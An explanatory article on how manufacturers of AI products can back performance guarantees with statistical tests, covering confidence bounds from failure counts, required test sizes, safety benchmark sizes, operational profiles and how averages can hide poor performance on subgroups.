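# Statistical testing and manufacturer guarantees for AI products

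## What a manufacturer's guarantee promises and what a test samples

Statistical testing means running a product on a sample of inputs, counting the failures, and inferring from the count how often the product will fail in later use. Makers of AI products rely on it heavily because nobody can yet predict from a trained neural network's internals what it will do with every input it might meet. They give guarantees based on these tests, and sometimes without them. A *guarantee*, in the broad sense, is any promise by a manufacturer about how a product will perform. The word covers promises as different as an advertised accuracy figure, a clause in a contract, a statement to a licensing authority and an offer to pay for accidents.

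Suppose a company sells an AI assistant that reads invoices, letters and forms and enters their contents in a customer's records. The company promises at most one serious error per 1,000 documents. Before testing begins, it defines in writing what counts as a serious error, such as a wrong amount or a wrong payee. An output that contains such an error is a *failure*. Each document is a *trial*, meaning one independent opportunity to fail. The *failure rate* is the probability of failure per document under stated conditions; for a car, it would be the expected number of failures per mile or per hour. The company therefore promises a failure rate of at most 0.001.

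### Four kinds of guarantee

The simplest guarantee is a statement of measured performance, for example, that the assistant made eight serious errors in 10,000 test documents. Strictly speaking, this describes past results, but buyers reasonably take it as a forecast about their own documents. Wiesbrock (2026) points out in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, a technical report from a Berlin engineering firm, that a customer who hears "99.9% accuracy" takes it to mean accuracy where the product will be used, regardless of what the tester measured.

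A guarantee written into a contract gives the customer a remedy if the product misses the promised figure. Mosaic, an insurer based in Bermuda, covers AI providers who owe their customers money when a model misses an agreed accuracy target. Its head of AI underwriting gave examples in The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*: a quality-control system that detects 95% of defects, a fraud detector that identifies at least 98% of fraudulent transactions, and a valuation model that comes within 10% of the final sale price. A tester can check the two detection rates as stated. To check the valuation target, the tester must first know what share of valuations has to fall within 10%, since the target doesn't specify whether it applies to all of them or only some.

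A manufacturer's declaration of safety to a regulator need not contain a failure rate. California's earlier rules for driverless cars, summarised in CalChamber Alert's *State OKs Driverless Testing, Public Use Rules for Autonomous Vehicles*, required a manufacturer to certify that it had tested the vehicle and "is satisfied the vehicle is safe for deployment on public roads". Draft rules from the state's motor vehicle department (California DMV, 2025) also require the manufacturer to name the car's operational design domain (the conditions in which it is meant to work) and to certify that the car cannot drive itself anywhere else. *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026) reports that the rules the department approved in April 2026 require 50,000 test miles at each phase for light vehicles. However many miles a car is tested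 for, someone still has to decide how safe it must be before they can be satisfied that it is safe.

A manufacturer may also offer to cover losses. BYD, the Chinese carmaker, has said it will pay for direct losses from accidents that happen while its assisted-driving system is steering on city streets. According to China Daily's *BYD offers to cover losses from assisted-driving accidents* (2026), the cover is free, lasts a year and has no cap, but it applies only to drivers who follow the system's rules. The offer contains no accident rate, and BYD could make the same offer for a car that crashed often if it were able and willing to pay. TechRepublic's *BYD Offers Crash Cost Coverage for God’s Eye Assisted Driving* (2026) pointed out that an offer to pay does not amount to accepting legal responsibility for every crash.

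Such an offer can still change how people use the product. The Standard's *BYD makes safety pledge for cars with proprietary assisted driving in China* reported that BYD had earlier promised to cover losses in automated parking, with no insurance claim needed. BYD says that use of the parking function then rose from 21% to 93%, and that accident rates stayed close to zero. The accident claim is about the product, but calculating a failure rate would require counts of accidents and parking manoeuvres.

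Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the most extreme example of a guarantee that differs from the product's expected performance. The reinsurer tells AI providers that with its cover they can guarantee that a fraud detector "will catch all fraudulent transactions", because Munich Re pays the loss whenever the detector misses one. In the same text it concedes that every model makes mistakes. Munich Re therefore knows that the guarantee is false as a forecast, but it is still sound as a promise to pay.

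The maker of the document-reading assistant could advertise its one-in-1,000 figure, write it into a contract with a refund attached, or cite it to a regulator as grounds for calling the product safe. It could also drop the figure and promise to pay for every serious error. The law treats these promises differently, but a sample of test documents provides direct evidence only about the figure.

### Batches of goods and samples of inputs

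Manufacturers were backing promises with samples long before software existed. During the Second World War, the US military needed to catch dud bullets before they reached battle, but firing every bullet to test it would have left none to ship. According to *What is Acceptance Sampling?* in the NIST handbook, the statistician Harold Dodge's solution was to test a random sample from each batch and accept or reject the whole batch based on the results.

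In an example from Minitab's software guide, *All statistics and graphs for Attributes Acceptance Sampling*, the inspector draws 52 units and accepts the batch if no more than two are bad. A batch with 1.5% bad units passes about 95% of the time. A batch with 10% bad units, which the buyer would not want, still passes about 10% of the time. NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* calls the chance of rejecting the good batch the producer's risk and the chance of accepting the poor one the consumer's risk.

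The NIST handbook says that the main purpose of this kind of sampling is to decide whether to accept a batch, not to estimate its share of bad units. An accepted batch may still contain some. Standard B762, from the standards body ASTM, states that any such plan depends on a buyer who is willing to take batches with some bad articles.

Every copy of a given version of an AI model has the same parameters (the numbers set by training), so there is no batch to sample. An inspector learns nothing from a second copy, and a weakness in one copy is in all of them. A soldier with a dud bullet can load another, but a customer whose assistant misreads a certain layout of invoice will have the same problem with a fresh copy. Software also does not wear out. In the NASA paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli note that its faults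 are there from the beginning, and that chance enters through the inputs the surroundings happen to supply.

Software testers sample inputs, and whether this makes their work comparable to factory inspection is an old dispute. *Release Testing for Probable Correctness* (Hamlet, 1985) notes that with software "there is only one unit produced", a problem that seems to disappear if each test run counts as a member of the sample. Hamlet was not convinced. A software tester has to know what typical use looks like to draw a fair sample, but a factory inspector does not. Inputs are also distorted by the time they reach the inner parts of a program. Hamlet compares the tester to someone who draws balls from an urn, concludes that they are all silver, and then learns that the urn held polished brass and steel and that the drawing mechanism was a magnet.

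This is a strong objection to trying to show that a program is entirely correct, as Hamlet wanted to do. It weakens a guarantee about use much less. Customers also reach the program through its inputs, so if their inputs are selected in the same way as the tester's, their sample of its behavior will have the same bias. The tester therefore needs a sample with the same mix of documents that customers will send.

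Engineers call those proportions the *operational profile*, which describes the kinds of input a product receives in use and the frequency of each. *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1997), written for the European Space Agency, defines statistical testing as testing in which a random process produces test cases with the same probabilities as real use. The conclusion about use holds only if the profile is right, a condition that *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory* (2024) applies to the whole method. Wiesbrock gives the example of an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs will measure about 94% accuracy, and one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs will measure about 86%.

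Some engineers reject any statistical treatment of software. Daniels and Tudor argued in 2022 that modelling a program's runs as independent pass-or-fail trials is flawed. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replied that their examples did not meet the conditions for such a model. This reply defends the mathematics, but each tester still has to show that the conditions hold for the product being tested.

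### What one error shows

Even a computer that runs tests day and night has to sample. *Software Testing by Statistical Methods* (Banks, Dashiell and colleagues, 1998) gives the usual reason, which is that the possible inputs and their sequences make too many combinations. If only 20 digits vary on an invoice, for example, there are 10<sup>20</sup> possible invoices. At a million a second, the assistant would need 10<sup>14</sup> seconds, or about three million years, to read them all. Differences in wording, layout and scan quality would add more combinations.

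Banks and colleagues hold that when a conventional program has to follow a published standard, failing a single test proves that it does not conform, but passing every test does not prove that it does. In the University of York's *Are we nearly there yet?* (2020), Simon Burton, a safety engineer at Bosch, quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra as saying that tests can reveal bugs but cannot establish that there are none.

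A failed test means less for a learned system than for conventional software. Wiesbrock argues that if a classifier mistakes a panda for a gibbon, nobody can conclude that it is defective, because one mistake in 10,000 images may be good enough for the customer. There is also no faulty line of code to look for, because training adjusts many parameters together to get as many examples right as possible, and nobody expects it to get them all right. Even a safety test can allow errors. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) describes a test on 100,000 images in which a stop-sign detector can miss 148 signs and still pass.

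Wiesbrock says that engineers cannot fix bugs in AI systems, which is a little too strong. A maker can retrain a model on the cases it got wrong, though the result is a new model that needs its own test. Ordinary programs also go on sale with many bugs. Littlewood and Strigini cite a study of field data in which some 30% of the faults would each show up less than once in 5,000 years of operation. Predictability does not distinguish ordinary programs from AI models either. A conventional program that fails on an input will fail on it every time until somebody removes the fault, while many language models choose their words partly by a random draw and so can handle the same document correctly one time and incorrectly the next. But Littlewood and Strigini define an input as everything that affects the output, which includes the random draw.

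A single wrong output breaks a conventional specification, because the specification requires the right output for every legal input. The company's promise about the document-reading assistant allows for some serious errors, so one such error does not break it, though it would if the company had promised that there would never be any.

### One serious error per 1,000 documents

A product can meet the guarantee and still make more errors than a customer might expect. If the failure probability for each input is *p*, the chance of at least one failure in *n* inputs is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, a formula that Butler and Finelli use for control software. If *p* is exactly 0.001, the chance of at least one serious error in 1,000 documents is about 63%, and the chance of two or more is about 26%. A customer who finds two serious errors in the first 1,000 documents has some reason to suspect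 that the company has broken its promise, but no proof.

If customers together put a million documents a day through the assistant, it can make 1,000 serious errors a day, or 365,000 a year, without the company breaking its promise.

Those errors may not be spread evenly across documents. Suppose that 1% of the documents are handwritten forms, and that the assistant fails on 5% of them but on only 0.05% of everything else. The overall failure rate is 0.01 × 0.05 + 0.99 × 0.0005 = 0.000995, which is just within the promised limit. A clinic that sends only handwritten forms would see about 50 serious errors in every 1,000 forms.

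All of this arithmetic assumes a known failure rate, but nobody knows the rate. From a test result, the company can compute an upper limit on it at a stated *confidence level*, usually 95% or 99%. A 95% confidence level means that if the company repeated its test many times, with a fresh random sample of documents each time, the method would give a limit at or above the true failure rate in at least 95% of the tests. People often shorten this to a 95% probability that the true rate lies below the limit, and *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* words it in much that way, but that is a different claim. The limit from the company's one test is either high enough or too low, and the confidence level is not the probability that the assistant is safe.

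## From a count of failures to a limit on the failure rate

The limit is easiest to compute when the assistant makes no serious errors in the test. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* documents is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, a test of 100 documents will have no failures about 90% of the time, while a test of 2,995 documents will have none just under 5% of the time.

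To turn this into a limit, the company looks for the failure rate at which its clean run would have had a probability of exactly 5%. Any higher rate would make such a run rarer still. Setting (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05 and solving for *p* gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

This is the 95% *upper confidence bound* on the failure rate. For 99% confidence, 0.01 takes the place of 0.05.

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the same formula for small medical trials and use it to choose the number of patients. In their example, up to 31% of patients on a cancer drug permanently lose some hearing, and researchers want to know whether an added treatment lowers that rate. If seven patients take the combination and all keep their hearing, the researchers can be 90% confident that the rate is below 31%. Carter and Woolson warn against concluding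 from such a small trial that a treatment is harmless.

For larger samples, the bound is about 3/*n*, because (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> is close to *e*<sup>−*np*</sup> when *p* is small, and *e*<sup>−3</sup> is about 0.05. Doctors know this as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember it whenever they read of an operation with a complication rate of zero. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug-safety staff use it for side effects that no patient had during the trials.

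| Promised failure rate | Clean trials needed at 95% confidence | Clean trials needed at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

The company therefore needs to test 2,995 documents without finding a serious error to promise, with 95% confidence, at most one such error per 1,000 documents. It would need ten times as many documents to promise a rate ten times lower, but only about 50% more to raise its confidence to 99%.

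The formula assumes that the trials are independent and that each has the same probability of failure. If the tester draws documents at random from the mix that customers send, each draw has the same probability of failure before its document type is known, even if the assistant does much worse on handwritten forms than on printed invoices. The bound does not hold for a different mix, and it is usually too low if the documents come in related groups.

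*Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) tests a system that turns plain-language descriptions into models in SysML v2, a formal language for engineering designs. All 604 cases ended without an error. The paper reports a success rate of at least 99.51% at 95% confidence, rather than 100%, and only for cases drawn from the same mixture.

Published bounds can differ because they use different conventions. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) gives an upper bound of 0.00053% for language models that made no errors at an evaluation size of one million, while the rule of three would give 0.0003%. The higher figure matches a two-sided 99% interval, which allows only a 0.5% chance that the upper end is too low.

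Trials can also be expensive. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, mention a set of 510 contracts that law students and attorneys labelled at an estimated cost of $2 million. No failures in all 510 would support a limit of about 0.6% on the failure rate. At the same price per contract, a test long enough to support a limit of 1 in 1,000 would cost about $12 million.

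### Tests that allow some failures

A product passes a *zero-failure test* only if it completes a fixed number of trials without failing. This protects the customer, but a manufacturer can easily fail the test with a product that is better than promised. An assistant with a true failure rate of 1 in 2,000, half the promised rate, passes the 2,995-document test only 22% of the time. To have a 95% chance of passing, it would need a failure rate of about 1 in 58,000.

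A longer test can allow some failures. The method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934 extends the reasoning about clean runs to any number of failures. If the tester sees *k* failures in *n* trials, the 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which *k* or fewer failures would have a probability of exactly 5%. In symbols, it is the *p* that solves

Σ<sub>*i*=0…*k*</sub> C(*n*, *i*) *p*<sup>*i*</sup> (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*−*i*</sup> = 0.05

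where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* of the *n* trials fail. With *k* = 0, the sum shrinks to the formula for a clean run. With one failure, the company needs about 4,740 documents to support 1 in 1,000, and with two it needs about 6,300.

The table gives the chance that an assistant passes four different tests of the one-in-1,000 promise, depending on its true failure rate.

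| Documents tested | Errors allowed | True rate 1 in 1,000 | True rate 1 in 2,000 | True rate 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,995 | 0 | 5% | 22% | 74% |
| 4,742 | 1 | 5% | 31% | 92% |
| 10,000 | 4 | 3% | 44% | over 99% |
| 20,000 | 12 | 4% | 79% | over 99% |

Wiesbrock gives a formula for planning a test when the maker expects the true failure rate to be half the promised one. If the company accepts a 5% chance of passing an assistant that is at the limit, and wants an 80% chance of passing one at half the limit, the formula gives about 20,000 documents, in line with the last row. The test can be much shorter if the assistant is far better than promised, but a company that has only just met its target will need a long one.

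A measured error rate can be below the promised limit while its upper confidence bound is above it. Suppose the assistant made eight serious errors in 10,000 test documents. The measured rate is 0.8 per 1,000, but the 95% upper bound is 1.44 per 1,000. The company can truthfully advertise the measured rate, but it cannot cite the test as support for its promise at 95% confidence, because that would have required four errors or fewer.

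The company also has to choose the size of the test and the number of errors allowed before it starts. Suppose it plans to test 2,995 documents and allow no errors, but after seeing one error it extends the test to 4,742 documents and allows that one. An assistant with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 can now pass either way, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%. If the company instead retrains the assistant after each failed test and tries again with fresh documents, but the failure rate stays at 1 in 1,000, the assistant has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

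Small tests leave a wide range of possible failure rates. In *PresenceBench* (2026), a study of how language models adapt to the user's state, human raters found 13 safety failures in 360 cases, or 3.6%, with a 95% interval from 1.9% to 6.1%. For Claude alone, they found 3 in 90, nearly the same rate, but the interval runs from 0.7% to 9.4%.

### Formulas that are too loose or too tight

Machine-learning theorists often use Hoeffding's inequality for this purpose. It states that the chance of the observed failure rate falling short of the true one by *t* or more is at most *e*<sup>−2*nt*²</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives *t* = √(ln 20 / (2*n*)). For 3,000 clean documents, the limit is about 2.2%, compared with 0.1% from the exact formula. To support a promise of 1 in 1,000 this way, the company would need about 1.5 million clean documents.

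Hoeffding's inequality is so loose here because it has to hold for every failure rate, including 50%, where results vary most from one test to the next. Results vary much less when failures are rare, but the formula doesn't account for that. Near 50%, the inequality is only modestly looser than the exact method. With 3,000 trials, it adds 2.2 percentage points to the observed rate, while the exact method adds about 1.5. The inequality is useful when a grader gives partial marks between 0 and 1, which the exact pass-or-fail formula cannot handle. A company that applies it to rare failures gets a valid limit, but the exact method could give the same limit with far fewer trials.

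The usual textbook formula errs in the other direction. It adds about two standard errors to the observed rate *p̂*, where the standard error is √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*). This relies on the central limit theorem (the CLT in the title of Bowyer and colleagues' paper), by which averages of many independent results approach a bell curve. If the tester sees no failures in 20 documents, the standard error is zero and so is the limit, even though 20 documents can't prove that the assistant never fails. Wiesbrock's simpler formula for sample size, which he offers for large samples, has the same weakness. When the observed failure rate is zero, the required number of test cases comes out as zero.

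Bowyer and colleagues simulated 80,000 tests of 3 to 100 questions. At 100 questions, the textbook 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or Wilson's 1927 interval, and consider the Clopper-Pearson interval wider than necessary.

This is good advice for reporting how well a model did, but less good for giving a guarantee. For 3,000 documents with no failures, Wilson's formula gives an upper limit of 0.09%. An assistant with a true failure rate of 0.095% would get through 3,000 documents without a failure 5.8% of the time, so the limit would be too low more often than the stated 5%. The simulations would probably have missed this, because they drew true accuracies evenly from 0 to 100%, and very few of those are near 99.9%. The exact bound is higher because it never falls below its stated confidence level, and a customer relying on a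 guarantee has reason to want that.

### What a probability statement needs

Even trained people often mistake a 95% confidence level for a 95% probability that the true rate is below the limit. In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including clinicians, researchers and statistics teachers. They found such misreadings in every group. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* attributes the mistake to confusing what is known about the method before the test with what is known about a particular limit after it.

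This can matter a good deal to a buyer. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 document-reading assistants from different makers, 100 make one serious error per 10,000 documents, and the other 900 make 1.1 per 1,000, slightly more than promised. If all of them take the 2,995-document zero-failure test, about 74 of the good ones and about 33 of the bad ones pass. Nearly a third of the assistants that pass therefore make more errors than promised. The test still meets its 95% level, because fewer than 5% of the bad ones pass.

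Calculating the probability that a particular assistant is good requires knowing or assuming how common good assistants were to begin with. Statisticians call this assumption a *prior distribution*, and the method that combines it with the test results is Bayesian. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* points out that an interval with a 95% probability of containing the true value always requires a prior distribution.

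If the prior treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, 3,000 documents without a failure give a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.1%. This matches the confidence bound, but the prior is unrealistic. Before any testing, it assigns a 50% probability to the assistant getting more than half of all documents wrong, which no seller believes.

A more realistic prior can greatly change the answer. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a contrast agent, used in medical scans, that causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new agent has caused no serious reactions in its first 167 patients. The rule of three puts its risk at no more than 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old agent. Winkler and colleagues instead start by assuming that the new agent is on average as risky as the old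 one, with a 95% chance that its risk is below 0.75%. After including the 167 patients, they calculate a 95% probability that the risk is below 0.11%. Both calculations use the same patient data, so the sixteenfold difference comes from the starting assumption.

A manufacturer could choose an optimistic prior to make a short test look impressive. A buyer who receives a Bayesian figure should ask what the prior was and what evidence supports it. The confidence bound needs no prior, which is a good reason to prefer it in a promise between parties who do not trust each other.

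The rule-of-three limit is a poor choice for some other purposes. The newborn daughter of one of the three authors was the first child to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. With the limit as the test's false-positive rate, the probability that she had the disorder was 1.8%. With the authors' Bayesian estimate of that rate, it was 5.3%. The limit assumes a higher false-positive rate, which is cautious about the test but makes the disorder look less likely. Similarly, a company that sets money aside for refunds needs to know how many errors to expect, and a 95% limit will usually overstate that number.

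### Clean runs on safety benchmarks

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the calculation for runs with no failures to safety benchmarks, many of which are fixed sets of prompts designed to elicit harmful output from a language model. AdvBench, one of the most widely cited, has 520 prompts. If a model produces no harmful output on any of them, the 95% upper bound on its harm rate is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. A model with a true harm rate of 1 in 1,000 would have the same clean record 59.4% of the time, though the benchmark would catch nearly every model with a rate of 1 in 100.

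A clean run is also weak evidence of improvement. Suppose a developer believes that a new version has cut the harm rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. The chance of a clean run on 520 prompts is 59.4% at the higher rate and 77.1% at the lower one. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a *likelihood ratio* of 0.77, and a clean run multiplies the odds of the higher rate by this ratio. Someone who began with even odds would still give the higher rate a probability of about 44%.

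Kaur's table shows how many harm-free trials each claim requires. The rows about odds compare the harm rate at the top of each column with a rate half as high.

| Claim | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of the higher rate fall by half | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A model at this rate passes less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
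| Odds of the higher rate fall tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds of the higher rate fall a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Which row to use depends on how bad a mistake would be. A regulator who starts from even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay would need the last row. Of the eight evaluation suites that Kaur examined, seven have at least 299 prompts, but none has 2,995. The largest has 2,100. The harm rates in these calculations are assumptions, and the suites do not all measure harm, since one checks whether models refuse harmless requests.

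Kaur also concludes that when harm is fairly common, a clean run is stronger evidence than a single failure. This is correct but easy to misread, because at such rates both results can count in the model's favour. On 520 prompts, a tester would expect about five harmful outputs at a rate of 1% and two or three at 0.5%. Seeing only one therefore favours the lower rate by a factor of almost seven, and seeing none favours it by a factor of about 14. When the choice is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, a single harmful output favours the higher rate, and it is stronger evidence for that rate than a clean run would be for the lower one.

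### Showing that one model is better than another

Manufacturers often promise that a new version is safer than the last, but showing this takes more testing than setting an upper limit on one version's failure rate. Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,679 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, at a one-sided 5% significance level. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance of detecting that fall (the *statistical power* of the test) is 22.6%.

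This is because both counts are subject to luck. On 3,679 prompts, the older model would produce about 37 harmful outputs and the newer one about 18. The expected difference is 19, but chance typically moves it by about seven in either direction. A test on a few hundred prompts would compare counts such as three and one, a difference that chance could easily produce.

Comparing 3,679 with the 299 clean trials that bound a single model at 1% exaggerates the difference in testing needed, because a model with a harm rate of 0.5% would pass the 299-trial test only 22% of the time. By Wiesbrock's formula, a test needs about 2,000 prompts to have an 80% chance of showing that such a model is below 1%. The comparison needs about 7,400 across the two models, nearly four times as many. If both models answer the same prompts, the tester can compare them prompt by prompt, which reduces the number needed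 when the models tend to fail on the same prompts.

*PresenceBench* reports a difference that looks large but is weak evidence. Raters found safety failures in 6 of 72 cases under one experimental condition and in 1 of 72 under the plain condition. The 95% interval for the difference in failure rates runs from 0.6 percentage points lower under the experimental condition to 15.7 points higher, so it includes zero. The paper treats the result as a hypothesis for further study.

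### Guidance on reporting uncertainty

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST, introduces a February 2026 report and distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the larger population of similar questions. A guarantee about use should be based on accuracy on the population. The interval around that estimate is wider because it accounts for chance in which questions were included in the benchmark. The difference between two models can therefore be statistically significant on the benchmark but not on the population.

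NIST suggests narrowing the intervals with statistical models that estimate how hard each question is. It tried this on results from 22 language models and three benchmarks, and acknowledges that the method needs extra assumptions. The method is less promising for rare failures, because a test with no failures gives no information about which questions are harder.

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) presents a separate draft of voluntary practices, including how to analyze and report results. In August, NIST (2026) also announced TEVV-Athlon, a framework for assessing the effects of AI systems in real applications.

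The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine governments and the European Union, built on the draft practices in July in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The paper advises evaluators to weigh statistical power against cost when they choose the number of test items, but it does not cover how to interpret the results.

Without running any further tests, developers could publish the exact number of harmful results and the exact number of trials for each harm measure. Nobody outside the company can compute a bound on the failure rate without both numbers. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about leading models, Kaur found only one harm measure for which the developer gave both.

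## Choosing test inputs that stand for real use

If the company fills its 2,995-document test with paperwork from its own office, passing without errors supports a promise only about that kind of paperwork. To make a promise about customers' documents, the company has to find out what customers send and build the test to match.

The tester starts with the operational design domain, which for the document-reading assistant might be clear scans of business documents in English or German. The tester then divides the domain into kinds of input, such as printed invoices, letters and handwritten forms, and estimates each kind's share of use. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) describes the domain as an operational profile without the frequencies. A carmaker that lists rain, darkness and motorways as permitted conditions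 still has to work out how much driving will happen in each.

The tester can then draw documents at random in those proportions, or choose how many of each kind to test and correct for the choice afterwards. If kind *i* makes up a share *w<sub>i</sub>* of use and the product fails on a fraction *p<sub>i</sub>* of it, the overall failure rate is

*p* = Σ *w<sub>i</sub>* *p<sub>i</sub>*

Suppose 1% of customers' documents are handwritten, but the company tests 1,000 handwritten forms and 2,000 other documents. It finds 50 serious errors on the forms and one on the rest. The raw error rate is 51 in 3,000, or 1.7%, which is 17 times the promised limit of 0.1%. Weighting the 5% rate on forms and the 0.05% rate on the rest by their shares of use gives an estimate just under the limit. The test still doesn't support the promise, because one error in 2,000 documents is compatible with any rate up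 to about 0.24% at 95% confidence. Wiesbrock warns that testers who reweight old results must recalculate their statistical significance.

The mix of test photographs can decide whether his classifier of cats and dogs meets its guarantee. The maker has promised a German customer 90% accuracy. The classifier is 95% accurate on cats and 85% accurate on dogs, so it passes with 94% when tested on mostly cats and fails with 86% when tested on mostly dogs, though both testers counted honestly. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, so either tester could have weighted the results to get 3/7 × 85% + 4/7 × 95% = 90.7%. But these weights come from the number of animals, and the customer's photographs may have a different mix. If more than half of them show dogs, accuracy falls below 90% and the maker has broken its promise.

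### Estimating the mix

Usage records are the most direct evidence of real use. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which assesses teams of language-model agents, groups logged requests by features that predict difficulty, such as the type of task, and counts the requests in each group. It treats each group's share of use as uncertain. If *m* of *M* logged requests fall in a group, the method it uses puts that group's share between *m*/(*M* + *s*) and (*m* + *s*)/(*M* + *s*), where *s* is the weight given to the assessor's prior beliefs, often set at 1 or 2.

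With *s* = 2 and two handwritten forms in a log of 200 documents, the share of handwritten forms is between 1% and 2%. If an assistant fails on 5% of handwritten forms and 0.05% of everything else, its overall failure rate is just under 1 per 1,000 at a 1% share and about 1.5 per 1,000 at a 2% share. Chance variation in which documents reached the log widens the range further. The test's confidence level doesn't account for this uncertainty, because it is calculated for a fixed mix of documents.

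A general-purpose language model is much harder to profile than a document reader. According to *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026), its profile needs frequencies for combinations of factors such as purpose, language, user expertise, conversation history and document type. Usage logs contain few examples of some important tasks, privacy rules limit what developers can learn about individual users, and user feedback may be selective. The paper cites *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025), in which GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. A user whose work was 90% like the first test and 10% like the second would see about 87% accuracy, while one with an even split would see about 73%. The 2025 paper simulated its profiles from benchmarks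 and cautions that such stand-ins are not suitable for real deployments.

The mix of test inputs may matter less when a buyer only wants to know which model is best. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) reweighted the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, using published results for 15 models. This changed the models' scores but not their ranking. A stable ranking is little help to the maker, who has to guarantee a score.

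### Wiesbrock's model of a domain

Another difficulty is that the features of physical surroundings can combine in too many ways for anyone to look up a frequency for each. Ten features with five possible values each have almost ten million combinations. Wiesbrock proposes a *probabilistically extended ontology*. An ontology here is a structured description of the things that can occur in a domain, their properties and their relations, and his extension adds how often they occur.

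The engineer first enters the overall frequency of each feature, such as snow or fog. Weather services and railway institutes can supply many of these figures. The engineer then adds rules about which features go together. These can be strict, such as no snow on warm days, or loose, such as temperatures that tend to peak around midday. Loose rules have a setting for how much random variation to allow. An algorithm then finds probabilities for the combinations of features that keep the individual frequencies and follow the rules as closely as possible. If the engineer later splits "rain" into light and heavy rain, the algorithm recalculates the combinations.

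Wiesbrock's main example is an obstacle detector for driverless trains. The model first picks a type of line, with a 10% chance of an urban line and a 40% chance of a freight line. It then builds the track from three to seven sections, each with a length, a curvature and a direction. High-speed lines tend to get long, nearly straight sections, and urban lines get short, sharply curved ones. The model then adds weather, three of four possible signal types, stations, woods and roads with cars that cross the track. Each sample is a description such as "five sections, the first short and curving left". Software picks exact values within each range, and a simulator can turn the result into images for the detector.

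Wiesbrock says the engineer should keep dividing the domain until the failure rate is likely to be the same throughout each kind of input. He concedes that this is hardly possible to do systematically, but argues that any approximation is better than none. That is reasonable for an engineer who wants a better estimate. However, a customer with a guarantee needs to know how far off the approximation could be, and the model doesn't provide this by itself.

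Some of the example's numbers are placeholders. Every number of track sections is equally likely, and the cars' speeds don't depend on the crossing, although real drivers usually slow down there. Wiesbrock reports that in his earlier experiments even rough statistical models did much better than test sets built without frequencies. A research project has tried the railway model in an exploratory way, and he says the next step is a full test of an AI system. No evidence yet shows that failure rates from such a model match those of trains in service.

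### What an average hides

A sample that matches the proportions of real use contains few examples of anything rare. If 1% of documents are handwritten forms, a random sample of 3,000 documents includes about 30 of them. If the assistant makes no errors on the whole sample, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.1% for all documents but about 9.5% for handwritten forms. An assistant that fails on 5% of handwritten forms would process 30 of them without an error 21% of the time. This test therefore gives little assurance to a clinic that sends only handwritten forms.

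In a higher-stakes example from Wiesbrock, a safety requirement allows a train's detector to miss a person on the track at most once in 100 million cases. The detector misses people with light skin once in 10 billion cases and people with dark skin once in 50 million. If the two groups are equally common, the average is about one in 100 million, so the detector meets the requirement even though it misses people with dark skin 200 times as often as people with light skin. He concludes that the tester must show the limit holds for each group separately.

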